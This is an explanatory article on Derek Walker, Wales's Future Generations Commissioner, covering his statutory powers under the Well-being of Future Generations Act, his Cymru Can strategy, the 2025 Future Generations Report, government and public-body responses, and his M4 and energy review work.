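# Derek Walker, Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, and the Cymru Can strategy

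## Who is the Future Generations Commissioner, and what can he do?

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is an independent official who acts on behalf of people not yet born. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (the WFG Act) created the post and requires the Welsh Government, councils, health boards and other public organisations in Wales to plan for the long term. Derek Walker succeeded Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, on 1 March 2023, and his seven-year term runs until early 2030.

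Walker came to the job from Cwmpas, where he was chief executive for 12 years. Cwmpas helps people set up co-operatives, social enterprises and employee-owned businesses. *Meet the Commissioner*, his office's profile of him, describes it as the UK's largest co-operative development agency. Before that, Walker was head of external affairs at the Big Lottery Fund in Wales, which gave lottery money to community projects, and head of policy and campaigns at the Wales TUC, the trade union federation. He was also the first employee of Stonewall Cymru, the Welsh arm of the gay rights charity. He began his career at London Councils, the association of the capital's boroughs.

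Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, announced Derek Walker's appointment on 7 December 2022. In a written statement that day, he said that 55 people had applied and that a cross-party panel had advised on the choice (Drakeford, 2022). Jane Hutt, then Minister for Social Justice, chaired the panel (Welsh Government, 2022).

### What the WFG Act requires

The National Assembly for Wales, now called the Senedd, passed the law, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2015. Most of it came into force in April 2016. It sets seven well-being goals for the country:

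- **A prosperous Wales:** an innovative, low-carbon economy that uses resources efficiently and offers fair work.
- **A resilient Wales:** a biodiverse natural environment with the capacity to adapt to change.
- **A healthier Wales:** the best possible physical and mental well-being, now and later.
- **A more equal Wales:** people can fulfil their potential whatever their background.
- **A Wales of cohesive communities:** attractive, safe and well-connected places.
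- **A Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language:** this goal also covers heritage, the arts, sport and recreation.
- **A globally responsible Wales:** a nation that considers its effect on well-being in the rest of the world.

The first goal originally referred to "decent work". A later Welsh law changed the phrase to "fair work" in April 2024.

The duties apply only to listed "public bodies". *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for Senedd members (Minnis, 2026), counts 55 of them: the Welsh Ministers, all the councils and health boards, the fire and national park authorities, and national organisations such as Natural Resources Wales, Transport for Wales and the National Library. There were 56 until March 2026, when one body moved back into the Welsh Government. Private companies and UK Government departments are not listed, so the Act places no duty on them,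 even for their work in Wales.

Section 3 requires each body on the list to set and publish well-being objectives designed to maximise its contribution to each of the seven goals, and to take "all reasonable steps" to meet them. The body must publish a statement with the objectives, explaining what steps it will take, how it will pay for them and when it expects to meet the objectives. It must also report on its progress every year and review the objectives when it does.

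The Act also governs how a body goes about this. Section 5 lays down the sustainable development principle: a body must try to provide for people's needs today without leaving later generations less able to provide for theirs. To apply it, a body must take account of five things, which everyone in Welsh government calls the five ways of working:

- **Long-term thinking:** balancing short-term needs against long-term ones.
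- **Prevention:** using resources to stop problems from occurring or getting worse.
- **Integration:** considering how an objective affects the seven goals and the objectives of other bodies.
- **Collaboration:** working with others, or across departments, where that would help.
- **Involvement:** bringing in people with an interest in the goals, and making sure they reflect the diversity of the population.

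These are duties to consider. A council must weigh the long term against the short term, but the Act does not specify which should take priority.

Public Services Boards operate alongside the individual bodies. Each is a local partnership that includes the council, the health board, the fire authority and Natural Resources Wales. The board assesses well-being in its area and then writes a local well-being plan. Minnis counts 13 boards, several of which cover more than one council area, while the Commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives 12.

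### The Commissioner's powers

Section 18 of the WFG Act sets out the Commissioner's general duty. He must promote the sustainable development principle, acting as guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs and encouraging public bodies to think further ahead. For that purpose, he must also monitor and assess how far those bodies are meeting their objectives. The following sections of the Act give him powers to carry out this duty.

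Walker's mildest power is to give advice, under section 19. He may advise or assist any public body, and anyone else whose work might contribute to the goals, such as a business or a charity. He may also carry out research and encourage bodies to copy good practice or work together. Recipients have no legal duty to follow his advice or reply to it. Under section 42, however, a Public Services Board must ask for his advice while it is preparing its local plan. He must give the advice in writing within 14 weeks, and the board must publish it when it publishes the plan. The board may still disregard the advice, but readers can compare it with the plan.

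His strongest power is the section 20 review, a formal inquiry into how well one or more public bodies take account of the long-term impact of what they do. He can examine their objectives, the steps they have taken and whether they followed the sustainable development principle. They must hand over any information he considers relevant, unless the law forbids it. He must publish a report and may make recommendations.

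Section 22 requires a body to take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to or decides on an alternative course of action. These exceptions are wide, and the first depends on the body's own judgement. The body must publish a response either way, and if it does not follow the recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative it proposes. *Meet the Commissioner*, on the Commissioner's website, overstates the duty by leaving out the exceptions. Walker understated it when he told the Senedd committee that reviewed the Act that bodies must respond but are "not required to deliver".

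Howe used the power twice, first to review how public bodies buy goods and services, and then to review how the Welsh Government itself applies the Act. The government responded to the second review with an improvement plan. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review alone had sometimes prompted action, but the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, found it unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. In February 2026 Walker said he would announce the next review after the Senedd election in May.

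The third power, which is also an obligation, is to publish a Future Generations Report under section 23 at least a year before each ordinary Senedd election. The report sets out the improvements that public bodies should make. The Commissioner must first consult every public body, along with trade unions, businesses, voluntary organisations and residents' representatives. Howe published the first report in 2020 and Walker the second in 2025.

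Public bodies and Public Services Boards must "take into account" the report when they set or revise their objectives. A council that considers the report properly and then rejects its proposals has complied. The duty carries more weight for the Welsh Government because ministers must publish new objectives within six months of an election, so they cannot put off considering a report published the year before. The section 22 duty, with its two exceptions, applies only to recommendations from a section 20 review. The requirement to publish a response is arguably broader, because that subsection refers to "a recommendation made by the Commissioner" without naming section 20. However, its place in a section about review recommendations suggests that it covers only those.

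Until now the reports have come every five years. Senedd terms have dropped from five years to four, so the next report is due by 2029. Both Walker and the Auditor General have warned of the extra work.

### What he cannot do

Walker cannot block, suspend or overturn a public body's decision, and he cannot intervene in planning decisions. The Act gives him no power to fine anyone and no express power to take a body to court. Schedule 2 allows him to do anything he considers appropriate "in connection with" his functions, but the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee evidently thought that insufficient. In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), it recommended that the next Welsh Government consider amending the Act so that the Commissioner could start legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's goals and principles.

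Others can already try to challenge public bodies in court under the Act. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, told the committee that some of the Act's duties, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working, appear open to judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. But these duties concern procedure, so a claimant could show that a council failed to consider the long term and still have no ground for arguing that its decision was wrong. Several organisations pointed out to the committee that nobody has yet used the Act to challenge a decision successfully. Food Sense Wales, which campaigns on food policy, gave the example of failed attempts to use it against new fast-food outlets.

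Jane Hutt, by then Cabinet Secretary for Social Justice, called the absence of legally enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice". Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, sorts Welsh commissioners into three types. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, defend the rights of a particular group. Promoters advise and encourage, and the Future Generations Commissioner is the promoter. Walker told the committee that this was the weakest type.

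There is a case for keeping the commissioner's powers weak. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, reminded the committee of Israel's commissioner for future generations, who could delay legislation and whose post did not last beyond its first term. Several public bodies feared that stricter enforcement would replace collaboration with compliance. But Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, argued that guidance had been right for the early years and that progress now required a firmer approach. The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and settled on the power to start legal challenges as a limited step.

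### An imagined case: a council closes a swimming pool

Suppose a council is short of money and proposes to close its only public swimming pool. One of its well-being objectives is to help residents stay healthy for longer.

Before the vote, Walker can write to the council, which does not have to answer him. He might point out that the saving falls in this year's budget while the health board will bear the cost of poorer health over decades, and suggest that the two bodies look at sharing the pool's running costs. He can make the same points in public. The council should be considering them anyway, because prevention, integration and collaboration are among the five ways of working.

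If a council votes to close a pool, Walker cannot stop the closure or make the council vote again. If a developer then applies to build flats on the site, he cannot intervene in the planning decision either.

He can open a section 20 review. The council would have to give him the relevant papers, and he could examine whether its steps are consistent with its health objective and whether it took proper account of the long term. He might recommend that it estimate the effect on future health before it closes any other leisure facility. The council would then have to follow the recommendation as far as reasonably possible, or publish its reasons for refusing or doing something different. In either case, the pool would stay closed unless the council decided to reopen it.

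If the council published no response, it would breach section 22, but the Act provides no penalty. Howe asked the committee for the Commissioner to have the power to apply to the courts when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a review. For now, Walker could only draw attention to the failure.

### The Auditor General's separate role

Walker's job is easy to confuse with that of the Auditor General for Wales, who audits public spending and also examines bodies under the WFG Act. Under section 15, the Auditor General assesses whether a body followed the sustainable development principle when it set its objectives and took steps to meet them. The Auditor General must examine each body at least once in every Senedd election cycle, and reports the results to the Senedd. Walker, by contrast, chooses whether and when to hold a review. He also promotes the principle and helps bodies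 apply it, which the Auditor General's job does not include.

The council in the swimming pool example could therefore expect auditors to examine, at some point in the cycle, how it sets and pursues its objectives, whether or not Walker took an interest.

The two offices' work can still overlap, since a section 20 review can examine the same matters as an audit. To deal with this, the Act requires the Auditor General to consult the Commissioner and take account of his advice and reviews, and requires the Commissioner to have regard to the Auditor General's examinations. The two have also signed a memorandum of understanding. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, told the committee that someone starting from scratch would not necessarily design the duties this way.

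### Money and independence

Walker runs a small office. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* shows that the Welsh Government gave it £1,677,902 in day-to-day funding that year, about 11 per cent less than Walker had asked for. The office spent £1.634 million, nearly all of it on staff. At the end of March 2025 it had 27 employees, or one for every two public bodies, not counting the Public Services Boards.

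Walker's funding comes from the Welsh Ministers, which is awkward because they are a public body under the Act and he therefore monitors them. They also appoint him, set his pay and budget, approve his staff numbers and can dismiss him if they are satisfied that he is unfit, unable or unwilling to do the job. Schedule 2 makes the Commissioner legally separate from the Crown, and Howe's second review shows that a Commissioner can investigate the government. But reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules has stopped the office from saving up reserves to pay for them.

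The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee called the effect on section 20 reviews "unacceptable" and asked ministers for an urgent solution. It also recommended that the next government consider transferring responsibility for appointing and funding the Commissioner to the Senedd, with the law in place by early 2029, in time to choose Walker's successor.

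## What does Cymru Can set out to do, and what has the office done under it?

Cymru Can ("Wales can") is the strategy Derek Walker drew up for his seven-year term. He began work on it on his first day with a consultation called Our Future Focus, and launched the strategy on 14 November 2023.

In the exercise, the office tried to apply the Act's five ways of working to itself. Staff started with existing evidence, including 17 reports on future trends. They then went to meetings that other organisations had already arranged, held round tables with trade unions, private firms and the cultural sector, and ran an online survey that drew 208 responses. They also paid nine community partners to hold sessions for people who might not otherwise have had a say. Those sessions reached more than 200 people aged 7 to 70. Over the summer, the team chose its themes and worked out what a commissioner in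 particular could do about them.

In *Cymru Can*, Walker says more than 1,400 people were involved. The Commissioner's *Annual report 2023-2024* gives 1,331 "organisations and individuals". The figures may differ because some organisations sent several people.

Walker judged that good practice was spreading but public bodies were not applying the Act "at the pace and scale needed". They used the five ways of working inconsistently, and the quality of their well-being objectives varied. In his launch statement for *Cymru Can* (2023), he promised to move staff time into advice and assistance, and to carry out reviews where progress was too slow. He has since reorganised the office around a team of advisers who help public bodies with their objectives and plans.

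The strategy concentrates most of the office's resources on five missions: implementation and impact, climate and nature, health and well-being, culture and the Welsh language, and a well-being economy. Walker calls the first his core mission, because the other four depend on public bodies using the Act properly.

### The theory of change

The office plans each mission in Cymru Can with a "theory of change", a method in which an organisation writes down the problem, what it will do about it, how other people will behave differently as a result, and what will then improve. Each mission has a chart with columns for need, activity, outcomes and impact.

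The implementation mission addresses the patchy application of the Act that Walker had diagnosed. Its activities include better training and tools, a larger leadership programme for young people, and work with Audit Wales, the Auditor General's organisation, on a system for tracking well-being objectives. As a result, the office expects public bodies to set objectives that contribute as much as possible to the seven goals, feel more confident about planning for the long term, and know what good practice looks like. It also expects more people to speak up for future generations. The intended impact is that life in Wales improves, as measured by the 50 national well-being indicators that the Welsh Government uses to track progress towards the goals.

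Under this mission, the office launched the Ways of Working Progress Checker in February 2024 to help public bodies apply the sustainable development principle. Fifteen bodies had completed it when the office wrote its 2023–24 annual report, some months before the September deadline.

The chain is plausible as far as the outcomes. A council that receives good training may well write better objectives. The link from the outcomes to the national indicators is much harder to test, because there is no Wales without a commissioner to use as a comparison. Healthy life expectancy, for example, also depends on incomes, housing, smoking, new medicines and UK Government policy on benefits. A rise by 2030 would not by itself show that the office had helped, and if there were a fall, Walker could reasonably argue that it would have been larger without the Act. Comparing bodies that took his advice with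 bodies that did not would help a little, but those that ask for advice are probably already keener on the Act.

The office's own measurement framework goes some way to meeting this problem. The Commissioner's 2023–24 report describes four tiers:

- progress on the national indicators
- changes inside public bodies
- the office's own activity
- continuing evaluation and review

The second tier is the best test of the strategy because it concerns what other organisations do differently. One of its indicators is whether decision-makers understand what counts as preventative spending and act on it when they set budgets. The office planned to establish baselines in 2024, and had already analysed 236 well-being objectives and 2,052 of the steps that bodies had promised towards them. Even so, linking a change in a council's budget to Walker's advice would require further evidence.

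### Climate and nature

In this mission, Walker criticises public bodies for acting on climate change in some services but neglecting it in others, and for not always seeing how one problem affects another. He singled out low rates of tree planting, limited peatland restoration and the slow rollout of electric vehicle infrastructure, all of which depend on Welsh Government powers. The office planned to help public bodies deal with obstacles such as electricity grid access, and to press them to use their purchasing and planning powers to cut emissions and protect wildlife.

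Cymru Can aims for every Welsh public body to reach net zero, adding no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes, and to become "nature positive" by 2030. The impact column lists a broader target, that "Cymru" meets its net zero goals by that date. That would be a much larger achievement, since the country's emissions also come from farms, factories and private cars.

In July 2025, when temperatures were again forecast to reach 30C, Walker asked for long-term plans to protect people from heatwaves, especially those in poor health or poverty. He also proposed naming heatwaves, as forecasters do with storms.

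### Health and well-being

More than half of the Welsh Government's budget goes on health, yet levels of preventable illness remain high. Walker argues that rising demand will reduce the money available for housing, leisure and youth services, which help to keep people well. The office therefore planned to work with organisations inside and outside the NHS, showing them how they affect health and sharing examples of prevention. If the plan works, budgets will shift towards prevention, and the NHS and social care will share more data and money. Fewer people should then develop preventable diseases, and the gap between rich and poor areas should narrow.

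Walker returned to that gap in October 2026, when he warned that the NHS could not tackle health inequality alone (*In Wales, your postcode could cost you 19 years of healthy life*, 2026). His office had earlier published a guide that shows public bodies how to apply long-term thinking to the same problem.

### Culture and the Welsh language

Walker says public bodies often find cultural well-being the hardest part of the Act to understand, and his office's analysis found that their objectives and plans did too little to support it. Tight budgets also put arts and leisure services at risk. The office planned to respond mainly through advocacy, by publicising projects that use culture to solve other problems, such as loneliness, and by pressing public bodies to include more on culture and the Welsh language in their plans. It wants all of them to include cultural well-being in their objectives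 and to make progress towards the national target of a million Welsh speakers by 2050.

The main result the office reports is political. In his summary of the 2025–26 annual report, Walker writes that the office's work contributed to Welsh Government commitments to explore a new Culture Act and strengthen cultural provision. This is a modest claim that leaves open how much the office mattered, and the commitment on the Act is only to explore it.

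### A well-being economy

A well-being economy is one that governments judge by people's lives and the health of the environment instead of by gross domestic product. Walker thinks that public bodies too often pursue growth for its own sake while poverty increases and the country uses natural resources faster than nature replaces them. The office planned to advise on better measures of success, assess economic plans and build tools for businesses. It wants councils and regional bodies to base their economic plans on well-being, and more companies to adopt the seven goals.

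Its practical work since then includes helping Corporate Joint Committees apply the Act in their decisions. Councils use these regional bodies to plan transport, land use and economic development. Walker has also campaigned on pay, most recently in *Workers need Real Living Wage to prepare for a changing world* (2026), which he published in November. This mission relies more on persuasion than the others do, because the Act does not bind private companies.

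### Food, the first area of focus

Cymru Can has "areas of focus" that run through all five missions. Walker chose food as the first, and artificial intelligence and digital technology as another.

Walker started with food because farming affects emissions and wildlife, poor diets cause illness, and rising prices hurt the people with least money. Wales also relies heavily on UK and global supply chains, which a drought or a war elsewhere can disrupt. He accepted that Wales could not remove that dependence but argued that it should act where it could. He called on the Welsh Government to write a long-term food strategy under the WFG Act, and planned to help public bodies and Public Services Boards include food in their well-being plans.

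The Commissioner's 2025–26 summary reports progress on three fronts:

- The Welsh Government has committed itself to a national food strategy.
- Fifteen councils have received the office's encouragement to develop local food resilience plans, which aim to make an area's food supply more secure.
- The number of local authorities in Welsh Veg in Schools, a scheme that brings Welsh-grown vegetables into school meals, has risen from six to 18, out of 22 in Wales.

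Walker says his office's advocacy and practical support helped bring these about. The school scheme is the firmest of the three results because councils have already joined it. But the number of participating councils does not show how many vegetables children eat, or how much of the growth would have happened anyway. The other two results are promises and plans, and their value depends on what ministers and councils do next.

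### Advice, training and foresight

The office counts its advice, but the totals are hard to compare. In 2023–24 it reported more than 530 pieces of advice, with requests up 30 per cent on the previous year. Walker reported 825 pieces of advice or support in a letter to the Senedd in February 2026, while the 2025–26 annual report records 492 occasions of expert advice. The difference is unexplained, though "advice or support" may be a broader category than "expert advice", or the two figures may cover different periods.

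Walker promised to give more advice. If 492 and 530 measure the same thing, the office gave slightly less in 2025–26 than in the year of the launch, but it may have given more if the definition has narrowed.

The office ran 13 training sessions, workshops and events in 2023–24. More than 400 people attended, and the office reports that 100 per cent gained confidence in applying the Act. In 2025–26, participants gave its training an average satisfaction score of 6 out of 7. These scores are good, but they rely on participants' own opinions and do not show whether anyone changed a plan at work afterwards.

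Cymru Can also promised a hub for research on future trends. This became Hwb Dyfodol ("future hub"), a network for people who work on foresight, the practice of considering how the future might turn out and preparing for it. The network had more than 90 members by the time of the 2025–26 report.

The Future Generations Leadership Academy, which is older than the strategy, teaches people aged 18 to 30 about the Act and trains them in leadership, with support from businesses, charities and public bodies. More than 80 people had taken part when Walker launched Cymru Can, and another 35 joined in 2023–24. Two independent evaluations found that the academy had transformed participants' development as leaders and that they were influencing how their own organisations approached the well-being goals. The second finding is more useful than a confidence score because it concerns what happened after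 the course. Walker wanted to "radically increase" the academy's reach over the long term, which would require intakes larger than 35.

The Commissioner's survey report, *Deddf Llesiant Cenedlaethau'r Dyfodol a'r Comisiynydd* (October 2025), gives the results of the office's first survey of what people think of it, and concludes that stakeholders understand the Act well. According to the 2025–26 annual report, 86 per cent of stakeholders surveyed, presumably in the same exercise, had a positive impression of Walker and his team. This is encouraging for an office that relies on co-operation. But stakeholders have some connection to the Act or the office, so the result is little evidence of what the wider public thinks, and a positive impression of the Commissioner doesn't mean that a council will follow his advice.

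### The half-way review

The office promised a half-way review of Cymru Can for early 2026 but does not appear to have published any findings. There is no sign that the strategy's main structure has changed. The Commissioner's July 2026 annual report has the same five missions as the 2023 document and keeps food and AI as the two cross-cutting themes, now under the heading "critical focus". The office may still have changed priorities within the missions.

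The most visible developments of 2026 came later in the year, when Walker challenged ministers over roads and opened his first formal review.

### The M4 warning

The M4 is the main motorway through south Wales, and traffic often backs up around the Brynglas Tunnels at Newport. For years the Welsh Government planned a relief road south of the city, known as the black route. Mark Drakeford cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and its effect on the environment.

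Walker cites that decision in the foreword to Cymru Can as one of the Act's achievements. He writes that the road would have left future generations with more than £1 billion of debt and damaged nationally important habitats. Building a new relief road would therefore take away one of his best examples of the Act working.

On the morning of 6 October 2026, when ministers were about to announce their plans for the M4, Walker urged them not to "take Wales backwards". Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that he pointed to the summer's extreme heat and wildfires and reminded ministers that Wales had already rejected a relief road.

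That afternoon Mark Hooper, the deputy minister for transport, announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport. He also restarted design work on a third bridge across the Menai Strait, between Anglesey and the mainland, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026). Ames (2026), quoting the BBC, notes in *In search of the least best solution* that the M4 study could lead to a new motorway or wider tunnels. But the Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the black route itself, according to a news report that Black (2026) reproduces in *A U-turn too far*.

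Nothing suggests that Walker's warning changed the announcement, which came only hours later. He responded the same day with a second statement (2026), insisting that the transport plans must pass a "future generations test".

He has 18 months to press the point, and tolls and road charging are an obvious place to start. Ames criticises the earlier technical review of the M4, by the engineering firm Arup, for leaving them out on the ground that the government was not pursuing them. The Act requires ministers to take account of prevention, so Walker could reasonably ask why, before starting a study of roads, they excluded measures that might reduce traffic. He will also face pressure from the other direction, as Labour now supports an amended version of the black route, which its own First Minister cancelled.

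### Project Ynni

Walker announced a section 20 review of energy policy and decision-making on 15 July 2026, according to Business News Wales in *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). The review is called Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy.

He had first tried advising the government. In December 2025 he held a round table on community energy to follow up recommendations in his Future Generations Report, then hired the Institute of Welsh Affairs to help him prepare written advice. His *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026), dated 6 February, warned that renewable energy was not growing fast enough. He cited the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales, which advises the government on long-term projects and had concluded that capacity must quadruple by 2035 to meet existing targets.

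As well as the speed of construction, the review covers Walker's aim of giving communities a greater say in energy projects and a fairer share of the benefits, including through local ownership. In Marine Energy Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales announces review into energy policy and decision-making*, he also named energy saving in schools and hospitals and better use of public land as possibilities. Involving residents properly takes time, which can conflict with the "drastic acceleration" Walker is also asking for. How to achieve both is perhaps the most useful question the review could answer.

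The office set aside July and August to hear from communities, businesses and public bodies, and planned to announce in October what the formal review would focus on. By mid-November the Commissioner's *Section 20 Review* page (2026) listed at least ten bodies under review, including all four Corporate Joint Committees. That is similar in scale to Sophie Howe's 2020 procurement review, which covered nine, according to Senedd Research's *Back to the Future Generations Commissioner*. Project Ynni will end with a report and recommendations.

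Cymru Can promised more reviews of this kind. Howe carried out two in seven years, and Walker announced his first more than three years into his term. He would have to finish Project Ynni and two more reviews by early 2030 to exceed her total.

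## What did the Future Generations Report 2025 find, and what followed?

Derek Walker launched his first Future Generations Report on 29 April 2025, exactly ten years after the WFG Act received Royal Assent. He warned in the *Future Generations Report 2025* that without urgent action Wales was heading for an "unrecognisable future", in which climate change, loss of nature and inequality would leave people with fewer choices than they have now.

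Walker drew on national well-being statistics, discussions with hundreds of people from public bodies and other organisations, work with Audit Wales, and Sophie Howe's two section 20 reviews. The statistics are the most independent part of the evidence, because the Chief Statistician for Wales produces them separately from ministers and Walker. They were mixed, with employment and adult participation in sport rising while life expectancy worsened. Walker concluded that life might be getting better for some of the richest people in Wales but was getting worse for those with several disadvantages.

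The report follows the five missions of Cymru Can, with further parts on food, budgets, well-being objectives and long-term thinking. It contains 50 recommendations. The Welsh Government is covered by 46 and other public bodies by 23, so 19 apply to both.

### The main findings

Walker found strong support for the Act among public servants, but the well-being objectives they write do not always guide their work. He partly blamed "corporate centres", departments such as finance, procurement and property, because their processes often conflict with the Act. A council can have an excellent climate change objective and still choose its suppliers under rules that ignore it. Walker recommended mandatory training on the Act for these departments' staff. He also wanted public bodies to set their annual budgets against the national well-being indicators, and cited Ireland and Strasbourg as models.

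Walker's harshest criticism was that public bodies were cutting preventive budgets while the NHS struggled with preventable diseases. He called it "an act of collective self-sabotage". The Commissioner's *Future Generations Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) gives diabetes as an example. About 220,000 people in Wales have it, and Walker expects another 48,000 cases by 2035. Diabetes already takes 10 per cent of NHS funding, although most cases of type 2 are preventable.

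He recommended that the Welsh Government ring-fence money for prevention, so that nobody can spend it on anything else, and increase the amount over time. He also recommended that public bodies "map" their preventive spending. This means working out how much of a budget pays for stopping problems and how much pays for dealing with them afterwards, then gradually moving money towards prevention.

Walker found that the target of a net zero public sector by 2030 had prompted useful action, but that many public bodies would miss it without more resources. He proposed a team of experts to help them prepare projects that private investors would fund. He also wanted public bodies to offer land to community energy projects and commit to buying their electricity.

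One in six species in Wales is at risk of extinction, including the Atlantic salmon and the curlew. Walker argued that public bodies give nature too little priority because no law sets a target for its recovery. He asked the government to put a headline target for 2050 into primary legislation by 2026.

Walker found that culture is often among the first things public bodies cut, even though it helps prevent illness and reduce inequality. He recommended a Culture Bill that would make culture a statutory requirement. He also called Wales an "outlier" in the UK for having no long-term food resilience plan, and recommended that the next government write one.

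The finding on trust is less well supported. Walker says trust in public institutions is falling and cites low voter turnout. But turnout had been below half in every Welsh general election since devolution, so low turnout was not new. His summary also reports that the share of people who felt able to influence local decisions rose to 30 per cent in 2021–22. He may still be right about trust, but these figures do not show a decline. His recommendation that public bodies involve people more in decisions is sensible either way.

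Walker also wanted the UK Government, which the Act does not bind, to join the Welsh Government in increasing funding for public services every year.

### The Auditor General's report

Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, also published a statutory report in 2025, *No time to lose*, based on his staff's examinations of public bodies under the Act. According to Walker's report, Crompton concluded that the Act had become more prominent over ten years, but that bodies still had much to do to apply it to workforce planning, property and finance. They also needed better data and a clearer idea of what their plans would cost and achieve.

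Crompton's list of neglected functions closely resembles Walker's complaint about corporate centres. Both men put prevention first, asked the government to review the Act, and thought that public bodies could not make enough progress while ministers left the conditions around them unchanged. The auditors warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

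Crompton and Walker differ mainly in scope. Crompton judged how public bodies work, while Walker also took positions on what they should do, such as extending free school meals to everyone up to age 16, which a future government could reject without abandoning the Act. Their agreement therefore supports Walker's findings on finance, staffing and prevention better than it supports his whole list of recommendations.

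### The Welsh Government's answers

Jane Hutt, then Cabinet Secretary for Social Justice, gave an initial response in a written statement on 17 July 2025. Hutt (2025) accepted that "much more can and should be done" and described existing policy under each of Walker's missions, but left detailed consideration of the recommendations until the autumn. Walker was impatient, and wrote in *I expect daily urgency in leaving a better future to our grandchildren* that doing so was a legal obligation in Wales.

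The full reply came on 24 March 2026, nearly 11 months after the report and shortly before the Senedd election in May. In its annex, the Welsh Government (2026) gave a response and a reason for each of the 46 recommendations that applied to it. The replies fall into six categories:

| Reply | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 | Become a "Marmot nation" |
| Accepted | 12 | Set up an expert team to attract private finance |
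| Accepted in principle | 12 | Give public bodies multi-year funding |
| Considering for the future | 12 | Introduce a Culture Bill |
| Not applicable | 3 | Set one headline target for nature |
| Rejected | 1 | Ring-fence money for prevention |

"Adopted" generally means that the government thinks it is already doing what Walker asked. For example, the health secretary had announced the commitment to make Wales a Marmot nation on 26 March 2025, a month before the report came out. A Marmot nation uses the principles of Michael Marmot, a leading researcher on health inequality, to narrow the gap between rich and poor areas. The government also counted the recommendation for a green skills plan as adopted because of a plan from 2023. Walker may have influenced some of these policies while he was consulting on the report, but the published report cannot have caused them.

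Walker had asked Public Services Boards to assess the dangers that climate change poses to their communities. The government marked this as adopted, but its reply described its plan for reaching net zero, which is about cutting emissions rather than preparing for dangers such as floods.

An "accepted" recommendation is a firmer commitment, though sometimes to less than Walker wanted. The government said it was working with his office on the expert finance team. Hutt's earlier statement mentioned funding for one post, at Bannau Brycheiniog National Park, to develop proposals for investors, which is a start but falls well short of a national team.

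Walker recommended that the First Minister be responsible for the Act. The government accepted this in principle but in practice declined, saying that the Cabinet Secretary for Social Justice would stay responsible until the election, after which the next First Minister would decide.

The Welsh Government deferred the Culture Bill, saying it was a matter for the next Senedd. It also put off a review of the Act, because a Senedd committee was still holding an inquiry and ministers needed to consider the design and cost of an evaluation. These reasons are reasonable a few weeks before an election. But the Act requires the Commissioner to report at least a year before polling day, so an outgoing government can always leave the difficult recommendations to its successor by waiting long enough.

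Ministers replied "not applicable" to Walker's recommendation on a nature target. They argued that the Global Biodiversity Framework, the international agreement on protecting nature, has four goals and 23 targets instead of a single headline target, and that their own Bill took the same approach. Since they disagreed with the recommendation, "rejected" would have been a more accurate label.

### The refusal to ring-fence prevention

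The government openly rejected only one recommendation, to ring-fence money for prevention, which was central to Walker's case. Ministers objected that ring-fencing would take spending decisions away from the institutions that have to manage the money. They also said that prevention is hard to separate fairly from everything else, and that trying to do so might weaken the wider effort, presumably because managers would come to see prevention as a matter for the protected fund alone.

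The second objection has some merit, because a leisure centre prevents illness even though most people go there just to swim. If ministers ring-fenced only the budgets with "prevention" in their title, a council could protect a small health campaign and still close the pool.

Walker has a good answer to the first. A hospital with patients waiting in corridors will nearly always spend any extra money on them, and nobody can identify the person who will avoid a heart attack in 2045 because of prevention. Managers who are free to choose will therefore tend to fund treatment. The Act was supposed to correct this short-term pressure.

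Progress probably depends on mapping how much public bodies spend on prevention. Until a body knows this figure, neither Walker nor the government can tell whether its spending is falling or whether a ring-fence would work. His office and the government have agreed a definition of prevention, which removes one obstacle. But the government accepted mapping only in principle and would not require every body to use the same method. If bodies use different methods, their figures will be hard to compare.

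### The answers from other public bodies

In a statement accompanying the replies, the government endorsed 22 of Walker's 23 recommendations for other public bodies (Hutt, 2026). According to the annex, the exception was about setting budgets against the national indicators, which ministers thought might limit flexibility.

By July 2026, 50 public bodies had responded to Walker, or 89 per cent of those covered when he published the report. According to the Commissioner's briefing for new ministers that month, 22 per cent of recommendations had been adopted and 30 per cent accepted. These are probably percentages of all replies, since bodies could respond differently to the same recommendation. The equivalent figures for the Welsh Government alone were 13 and 26 per cent, so it was more cautious than public bodies as a whole.

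The bodies' comments show that accepting a recommendation did not always lead to action. All of them had adopted or supported the recommendation to involve the public more, according to the Commissioner's *Implementation and Impact* page, but Walker's office found that they still involved people on the organisation's own terms. Walker had also asked for training on the Act to be mandatory everywhere. Most bodies supported better training, but it remained inconsistent and was not mandatory in all of them.

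There is a similar gap on prevention, where 32 bodies have committed to mapping their spending and the office has been doing the work with five. This has not yet shifted any money. Walker reports in his summary of the 2025–26 annual report that 37 bodies have adopted or accepted the recommendation to work more closely with communities on local energy, but he does not say how many projects have followed.

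The best evidence that the report changed something is that all the Public Services Boards are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before the report. Walker had asked for these assessments by the end of 2027, and the remaining boards started within about 15 months. Some might have done so anyway, as councils are likely to review their well-being plans in 2027, but the timing and the close match with his request make it reasonable to give him some of the credit. The boards still have to finish the assessments and use them.

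### The rise in Real Living Wage accreditation

The Real Living Wage is a voluntary hourly rate based on the cost of living, and employers who pay it can apply for accreditation. Walker called it a critical step in tackling poverty, which affected 21 per cent of people in Wales and 29 per cent of children. He asked every public body to commit by 2027 to a plan for becoming accredited.

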